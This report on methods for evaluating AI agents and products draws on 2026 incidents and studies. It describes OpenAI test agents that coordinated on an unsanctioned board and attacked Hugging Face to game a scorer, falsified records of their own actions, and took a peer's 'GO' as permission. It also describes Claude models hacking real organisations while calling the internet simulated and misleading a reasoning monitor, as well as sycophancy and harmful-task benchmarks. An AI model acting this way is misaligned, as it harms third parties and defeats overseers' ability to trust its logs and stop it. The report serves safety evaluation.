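On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep each agent isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

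Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents' written reasoning suggests they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. Many agents already had the answer their task required but concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

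Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, compared with at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. The difference is partly a selection effect, because the board mostly attracted agents that were stuck and already looking for a way to cheat.

Other evidence shows the agents affecting one another more directly. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent working alone could not have done. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular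 tactics.

A test of 1,200 agents sharing a board is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200. A company that will run a thousand copies of Larch on shared systems should test many groups of agents on such systems, and count how often groups go wrong as well as how often individual agents do.

OpenAI's monitoring also failed during the incident, for two reasons. First, OpenAI already had monitors reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't switched them on for these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this is a generous test because it had refined that monitoring with hindsight from the incident. Second, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the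 leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what this meant. Testers should therefore stage an alarm and see whether it reaches someone who can stop the agents.

A log that an agent can edit is weak evidence of what the agent did, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents they studied had falsified some record of their own actions in about 7% of transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious attempts, but the researchers can't rule out better-hidden ones. They couldn't run the main model, and with six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the agents being studied rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

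The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves in this way, but it gives no estimate of how often they will.

### A simulation with a live connection

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Its fuller September assessment added a seventh, found in August among transcripts the first search had missed. A much wider search then found no other cases as severe. The instructions in all seven runs said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests had noticed.

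In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had changed its view, after rerunning the models from partway through the incidents and altering the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly to finish its task.

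Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of the harm from Opus 4.7, but probably less of the harm from Mythos 5. By varying the instructions and the surroundings separately, testers can find out before an incident whether clearer instructions would help.

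Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

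The two figures come from different models, tasks and internet connections, and use different definitions of an incident, so neither measures Claude's general rate of misbehaviour. The institute's figure describes one model in one exercise with an open connection. Anthropic's denominator includes runs in which various models might have reached the internet, whether or not they had any reason to. The institute no longer connects such tests to the internet as standard practice.

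Anthropic also checked which of its protections would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. A second monitor that sees only the agent's actions would be less likely to make the same mistake.

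Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one.

### Scoring agents on invented work

Incidents show what can happen, but they are a poor basis for comparing models because each happened under different conditions. Researchers therefore build standard sets of tasks and run several models on them using the same scaffold.

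*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 275 harmful tasks set in professional work. In one, a law firm asks the agent for a memo on whether a company broke privacy laws, and tells it to play down the legal risks so that the firm can keep the company as a client. The agents could run code, search the web and handle files, and had up to 25 turns. A language model then judged whether each agent had done the harmful part.

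The share of tasks judged unsafe ranged from 22.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models tested are now old, so the ranking matters less than the spread. All the models ran in the same scaffold, so most of the difference probably comes from the models. Three judges rated between 55.6% and 63.8% of the same agent's work unsafe, though they ranked the agents in the same order.

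Tasks like these are difficult for classifiers because the harmful instruction is one sentence in a long and otherwise legitimate assignment. SafePro's instructions average about 355 words, compared with 22 to 50 in the older agent tests that Zhou and colleagues list. Zhou and colleagues found that safety prompts, classification by a language model and separate guardrails helped, but they say agents still need more efficient protection. A classifier that works on chat requests may not work as well on office assignments, so a developer should test it on some of these tasks.

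In SafePro, the user asks for something harmful, but *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents whose job was legitimate but whose user pressed them to cut corners. One agent had to prepare a building permit for the next stage. According to the summary, every inspection had passed, but the original records showed a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding. The agent approved the permit after three messages urging it to keep things moving.

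Jia and colleagues ran 12 models through 1,072 simulated situations, each with two sets of instructions. One set told the agent it was trusted to work independently, and the other stressed that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. Judges rated 47.1% of all episodes unsafe on average, and the stricter instructions lowered the rate for most types of risk. A buyer comparing two agents should check that both were tested with the same instructions, because otherwise the instructions may explain the difference in their results. Another model played the user and adapted its pressure to whatever the agent did, so the 47.1% is not a rate for ordinary work.

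Both tests classify each episode only as safe or unsafe. METR's June progress report (2026) instead rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for how deceptive it was. This is more useful for choosing a remedy. An agent that openly deletes the wrong files needs narrower permissions, but if it hides the deletion, the company also has less reason to trust its other evidence about the agent.

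### METR's review of Anthropic's internal risk

None of these tests shows whether a company's overall use of agents is safe, because that depends on what the models can do, how they tend to behave, what they have access to and how well the company watches them, all taken together.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report attempts this for models as of mid-July, including Model 2. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely to be present in all circumstances. For misalignment that appears only in some circumstances, it relies partly on safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that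 Anthropic raised the rating because of the cybersecurity incidents.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

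The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself because it affects whether the risk will stay low. If good monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, the risk may stay low when a stronger model arrives, provided the monitoring keeps up. But if the risk is low because the models aren't yet able to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model weakens the argument. A company would be wrong to take METR's "low" as approval of its safeguards, because METR made no such finding.

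Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. A result of "low" means little if the same methods would probably have given that result even when the risk was high. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 10%. If the methods give a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, that result lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 8.6%.

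They also found the evidence on monitoring inadequate. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They couldn't investigate for themselves, so the review is better evidence about whether Anthropic's argument is coherent than about whether its facts are right. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's check before publication.

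METR had more access for its next review, the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive private data about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of its progress, though it admitted to being less confident on this point. As in the earlier review, METR was less sure that Anthropic would recognise when it should worry than it was that the present risk was low.

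Access has widened further. Since October 15, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as its own risk team does, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Reviewers with that access can test the monitoring themselves instead of reading about it.

Internal deployments also lack some evidence that reviewers have used for public ones. When METR (2026) agreed in March that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. A model used only by the developer's staff has no such public record, and a company deciding whether to start using a model has no record of use to rely on.

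### Settings nobody thought to simulate

A short test won't show what an agent does after failing for a day. SafePro allows 25 turns, and most ForesightSafety-SAGE episodes end after four, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Longer tests would help, but testers can simulate only the situations they think of, and the incidents also depended on combinations nobody had planned, such as an impossible task together with an open connection. Testers can search for such combinations by deliberately changing the sandbox, for instance by removing a file the agent needs or leaving a password where the agent will find it.

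Models can also recognise tests. METR warned in its March review that this could weaken the results of alignment tests, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation of its own argument. If Larch behaves better when it detects a test, a test that finds no misbehaviour doesn't show that Larch will behave well outside tests.

Tests can also overstate the risk. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped on a real network. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation and carried on, so a model's statement that it is in a test is poor evidence that its actions would be harmless outside one. Testers can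 get better evidence by replaying real work in a copy of the company's systems and comparing the results with logs of what the agent did on the real ones.

Most agent tests also stop at the agent's last action. They can record that Larch approved a permit or sent a misleading memo, but not whether a colleague noticed, whether a client relied on it, or how long the error took to correct. If the safeguard is an employee who approves each step, replacing that employee with a script that always clicks "yes" gives a cautious estimate of the danger. But testers can learn whether real employees would read the requests only by including employees in the test.

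## Testing the product with the people who use it

A product that gives mostly good answers can still do more harm the longer people use it. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading assistant, built on Larch, is wrong 5% of the time. While doctors check every answer, they catch four errors in five, so 1% of patients get a wrong reading. After some months of good answers, the doctors stop checking, so the share of patients who get a wrong reading rises to 5%. The doctors have become overreliant, meaning they trust the system more than its accuracy justifies. No test of Larch's answers would detect this, because Larch hasn't changed.

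Emotional dependence also takes time to develop. A companion app can be kind in every reply to a lonely user who gradually stops seeing friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that the problem extends beyond companion apps, citing evidence that a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose assistant shifted people's preferences towards AI for emotional support. It also objects that California's SB 243, like most product-safety rules, targets isolated interactions, while this harm builds up over many.

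Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

Other failures come from instructions that the provider changes after testing the model. On July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that feeds Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. xAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* that the update restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The Decoder reports that the instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and that the bot copied the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist.

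xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech reproduces. This is only partly convincing. The weights hadn't changed, so a sound test of them could have missed the problem. But Grok's model followed the instructions, and another model might have resisted them. xAI could find out by giving several models the same instructions and the same posts. Either way, a provider should repeat its product tests when it changes the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

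### Simulated users

The cheapest way to test a product in use is to have another language model play the user. Testers can run thousands of long conversations this way, including ones with a suicidal user, which would be unethical to stage with real people. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the product's memory of earlier sessions, and to check their simulated users with domain experts and against real user logs.

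The conversations have to be long enough. Suppose a companion app gives a harmful reply with probability 0.1% on each of the first 20 turns, and 1% on every turn after that. A tester who stops at 20 turns and assumes the rate stays the same would predict an 18% chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 turns. The true figure is

1 − (0.999^20 × 0.99^180) ≈ 84%

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. In tests on simulated high-risk conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long chats about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in long chats about harming others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT now responds safely. An improvement of 50% could mean going from 20% to 30%, or from 60%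 to 90%.

Scripted patients raise a similar problem. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. The researchers tested 60 clinician-written cases under 16 different conditions, producing 960 responses. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases.

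*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the test didn't match how patients use the tool, because the tool had to pick A, B, C or D and couldn't ask questions. On one asthma case, three models were right 0 to 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter, and 100% when they could answer freely. That is a serious objection to the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Across all 17 scenarios in that first experiment, more natural messages raised the scores of five general models by only 6.4 points on average. Neither study included a frightened person who leaves out a symptom or ignores the advice.

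### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift studies include people, whereas a benchmark tests the AI alone. If Larch scores 60 on a virology exam, and novices score 10 without Larch and 40 with it, the uplift is 30 points, which can't be calculated from Larch's own score.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

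METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the AI group, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

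Errors in the chat logs may explain why models with strong benchmark scores helped people so little. For one task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. People who used the AI more did no better in cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

A second trial found a much larger effect when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology questions and computer tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

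The two trials used models of about the same age, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. A novice can submit the model's answer to a written question, but still has to keep the cells alive in a laboratory. The laboratory trial is therefore more relevant to the risk of a novice culturing a pathogen. Neither trial supports claims about current products, because today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Participants' expertise can also matter. CSET describes an earlier study of attack planning in which differences in expertise affected success more than access to a model did.

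### A month, or a year, with a chatbot

Trials of chatbot companionship usually measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* assigned 981 people to different kinds of chat for four weeks, varying the voice and the topics. Neither made a significant difference to loneliness, dependence or time with other people. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the trial didn't randomise usage, so the reason may be that lonely people chat more.

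Researchers can better identify a product's effects on its users by changing the product itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking versions increased people's attachment, which peaked at moderate settings. Distress at separation rose by about two percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. A developer could use these results to choose how relationship-seeking to make its model, which it couldn't do knowing only that heavy users are lonelier.

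The comparison group also affects what a trial can show. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a random peer, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a peer became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Without the other two groups, the researchers couldn't have told whether the chatbot itself made a difference.

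*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This is some of the best evidence on a real companion product because it covers the timescale on which dependence might develop. But the participants chose to use the app rather than being assigned to it, and 63% of them didn't return for the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, which works only if they modelled the reasons for it well. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar link among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions.

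### The update that users liked

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users first. It often runs an A/B test, comparing those users with others who still have the old version. Because both groups use the product for their own reasons, the test is more realistic than a trial with assigned tasks.

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o with users before releasing it in ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the prepared tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and decided to release the update.

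The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday the 27th to limit the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The A/B test then also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault caused by training on them.

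Anthropic has since found the same tension in its own data. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming the user's belief that they are being persecuted. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Even if harmed users do complain, an average can hide them. Suppose 80% of users approve of the old version of a companion app. The new version harms one user in a thousand, and those users all disapprove of it, while 82% of the rest approve. The average still rises, to about 81.9%. A larger A/B test would measure that average more precisely without revealing the harm. To find it, the provider has to decide beforehand which harms to look for, and read some of the conversations.

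After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users to give direct feedback. These volunteers may spot odd behaviour sooner, but they are unlikely to include many people in crisis.

### One evaluation at three levels

In field testing, evaluators watch people use a product in realistic conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined field testing with two other kinds of test in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications.

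NIST chose harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. Giving away a television plot stood in for leaking private or dangerous information. A recipe that ignored someone's diet stood in for failures of personalisation, and invented travel directions stood in for confident falsehoods. In model testing, evaluators sent each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. Field testers used the applications to plan their own meals or trips, then filled in a questionnaire.

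NIST (2025) published example scores out of 10 for three applications, where higher means riskier:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because the tasks differ. Within each row, though, the results differ by level of testing. The fixed prompts alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the travel planner and a good deal wrong with the meal planner. One likely reason for the meal planner's result is that its prompts were awkward, asking for Fourth of July burgers for a vegetarian and then for someone with coeliac disease, while ordinary users may ask for easier things.

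The field scores average ratings from trained annotators and users, who don't always agree. Annotators gave the meal planner 3.56 and users gave it 2.03, so the users noticed fewer problems or minded them less. Users were harsher on the television guide, giving it 5.00 against the annotators' 3.58. In 111 of 741 judgements, the annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

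NIST says field testing can reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" a product does good or harm. The pilot is a modest start. Its annotators covered 508 conversations across all three levels, which is enough to find common faults but not a fault that affects one user in ten thousand. Testers who plan one meal also don't use the product for long enough to become dependent on it.

### Counting distress in live traffic

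Providers can look for rare events among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that last rate, a trial with 981 people would include one or two such users in a week, far too few to study. Among ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, the same share was about 1.2 million people.

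These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people also have crises without it. They also depend heavily on how accurate the detector is. Suppose 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The provider would count 0.14%, nearly three times the true share. Halving the false flags would lower the count to 0.09% even if the users hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its numbers.

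The weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly share, which could range from 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, to nearly 8%, if different people do each week.

OpenAI measured how much a GPT-5 update reduced bad responses in three ways, and the results differ considerably. The automated figures below follow from the pass rates it published:

| Kind of conversation | Automated test | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
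|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% fewer | 65% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% fewer | 65% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 94% fewer | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer |

The first two columns compare the update with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians found the smallest improvement, though one would expect them to find the biggest, because OpenAI had already said that the earlier GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. This doesn't prove that the automated scores are inflated, since the conversations differed and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, but it is a good reason not to quote the 89% alone.

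In Anthropic's study of live use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found severe potential to distort someone's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. They examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they might have missed a user who handed Claude one more decision every week but never had a conversation that looked severe. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

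### Incident reports

Incident reports describe harm in the most realistic setting, but they cover only what somebody noticed and reported. They can't show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. A rise in reports may mean more harm, more users or more newspaper coverage.

Incident databases also mix different kinds of evidence, so anyone who counts incidents should read the entries first. For example, OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) classifies the Mount Sinai study as an incident on the grounds that use of the tool had led to "actual instances of undertriage", although the patients in that study were fictional.

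Reports are most useful for deciding what to test next. OpenAI published its August 2025 statement about long conversations after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases", and by October it had a test set of difficult long conversations based on real scenarios. Lawsuits may bring out more detail. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that a court has combined cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. Their claims are allegations until a court has examined the evidence.

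### Who can run these tests

Outsiders can write scripted cases, recruit people for a trial or survey a product's users, as several of these researchers did. But only the provider can run an A/B test or search all its traffic, and it chooses what to publish. A regulator or auditor could ask the provider to run an agreed search and hand over only the counts. Anthropic's study shows this is feasible, since its software summarised conversations without researchers having to read them.

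Governments don't always publish the results of their tests. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a separate ARIA exercise whose results were never published. In it, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems.

Buyers can do some of this testing themselves. The hospital could take old scans with known diagnoses, put deliberate errors into the assistant's readings, and count how many the doctors catch in the first month and again in the sixth. This would measure overreliance directly, without putting patients at risk or needing data from Larch's developer.

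Even excellent product data would be little help in assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe. A year of ordinary use without a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a single skilled attacker could do, and no evidence about what a thief could do by running a copy of the weights outside the product.

Evaluators can also easily miss users who change products. If ChatGPT became stricter and its most attached users moved to a companion app, OpenAI's weekly figure for emotional attachment would fall, though those people might be no better off. OpenAI could not detect this from its own traffic, but researchers could with a survey that follows people from one product to the next.

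## Estimating what one more model adds when substitutes exist

People who want to do harm can switch products too. Some of those who succeed with Larch would have succeeded anyway with another chatbot or an open-weight model, so counting the attacks people carry out with Larch can greatly overstate how many it causes.

In a release decision, marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, while absolute risk is the total expected harm.

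Take 1,000 people who will attempt a certain kind of attack in a given year. With Larch, 2% of them would succeed. With the best existing substitute, 1.5% would, and with neither, 0.5% would. If everyone uses Larch once it is out, 20 succeed. What the release adds depends on what they would have used otherwise:

| If the developer doesn't release Larch | Successes without Larch | Successes with Larch | Larch adds |
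|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 use the substitute | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 400 use the substitute and 600 use neither | 6 + 3 = 9 | 20 | 11 |

In general, if N people attempt the attack and a share s of them would have used the substitute,

extra successes = N × [p(Larch) − s × p(substitute) − (1 − s) × p(neither)]

Larch does more than twice as much harm when s is 40% as when it is 100%, even though neither model changes. Testing the models cannot reveal s, because s depends on which models attackers have heard of, can afford and know how to run.

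The formula assumes that everyone would use Larch, which may also be wrong. If only 600 people used it, including the 400 who would otherwise have used the substitute, 14 attacks would succeed and the release would add 5 successful attacks, not 11. The formula also treats the number of attackers and the harm per attack as fixed. Publicity around a launch could attract more attackers, and a model that made each attack deadlier would add harm even if no more attacks succeeded.

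An increase from 15 successes to 20 is better reported as 5 more successes than as a rise of a third. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Why close substitutes are hard to compare

A trial would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% success rate with Larch and a 1.5% rate with its closest rival, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 2% with Larch and 0.5% with no AI would take about 860 in each group. Showing that Larch is better than no AI therefore takes a much smaller trial than showing that it is better than its closest rival. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total.

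Evaluators usually compare test scores instead, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and other open-weight models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how often to expect them. This is true of capabilities, since a tester can show that Larch troubleshoots experiments better than its rival without knowing how many attackers exist. But a four-point lead on a test doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed, which could be five or none.

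If s could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the substitute's success rate anywhere from 1% to 2%, Larch would add between 0 and 13 successes. It is more honest for a developer to publish this range than only the figure of 5, because a single figure hides how much the estimate depends on two guesses.

### Six steps for assessing a misuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess what open-weight models add to a particular misuse. They based it on threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

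1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond this.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier misuse studies checked against these steps were incomplete. They weren't necessarily wrong, but by themselves they couldn't show that open-weight models had made society less safe. The steps also explained some of the disagreement between researchers. One might point out that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another replies that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right, because the first is describing a threat and the second is describing the existing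 risk.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People have long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
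| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Vast numbers of images, models tuned to depict specific people, and documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so it is more practical to act against tailored models and the spread of images |
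| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake intimate images. Older tools existed in both cases, including Photoshop for images. The ratings differed because of how much easier the new tool made the harm and whether it also helped defenders. A company can run a flaw-finding model on its own software and fix what it finds, but a person in a fake image can't use the image model to undo the harm.

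The cybersecurity result depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which now needs rechecking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra's weights aren't public, but anyone planning to publish a similarly capable model should redo the assessment from the second step on.

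The result on intimate images is about open-weight models as a group. One more image model that is no better than those already on people's laptops might add very little harm, so its developer could truthfully report a low marginal risk even though this kind of abuse remains common.

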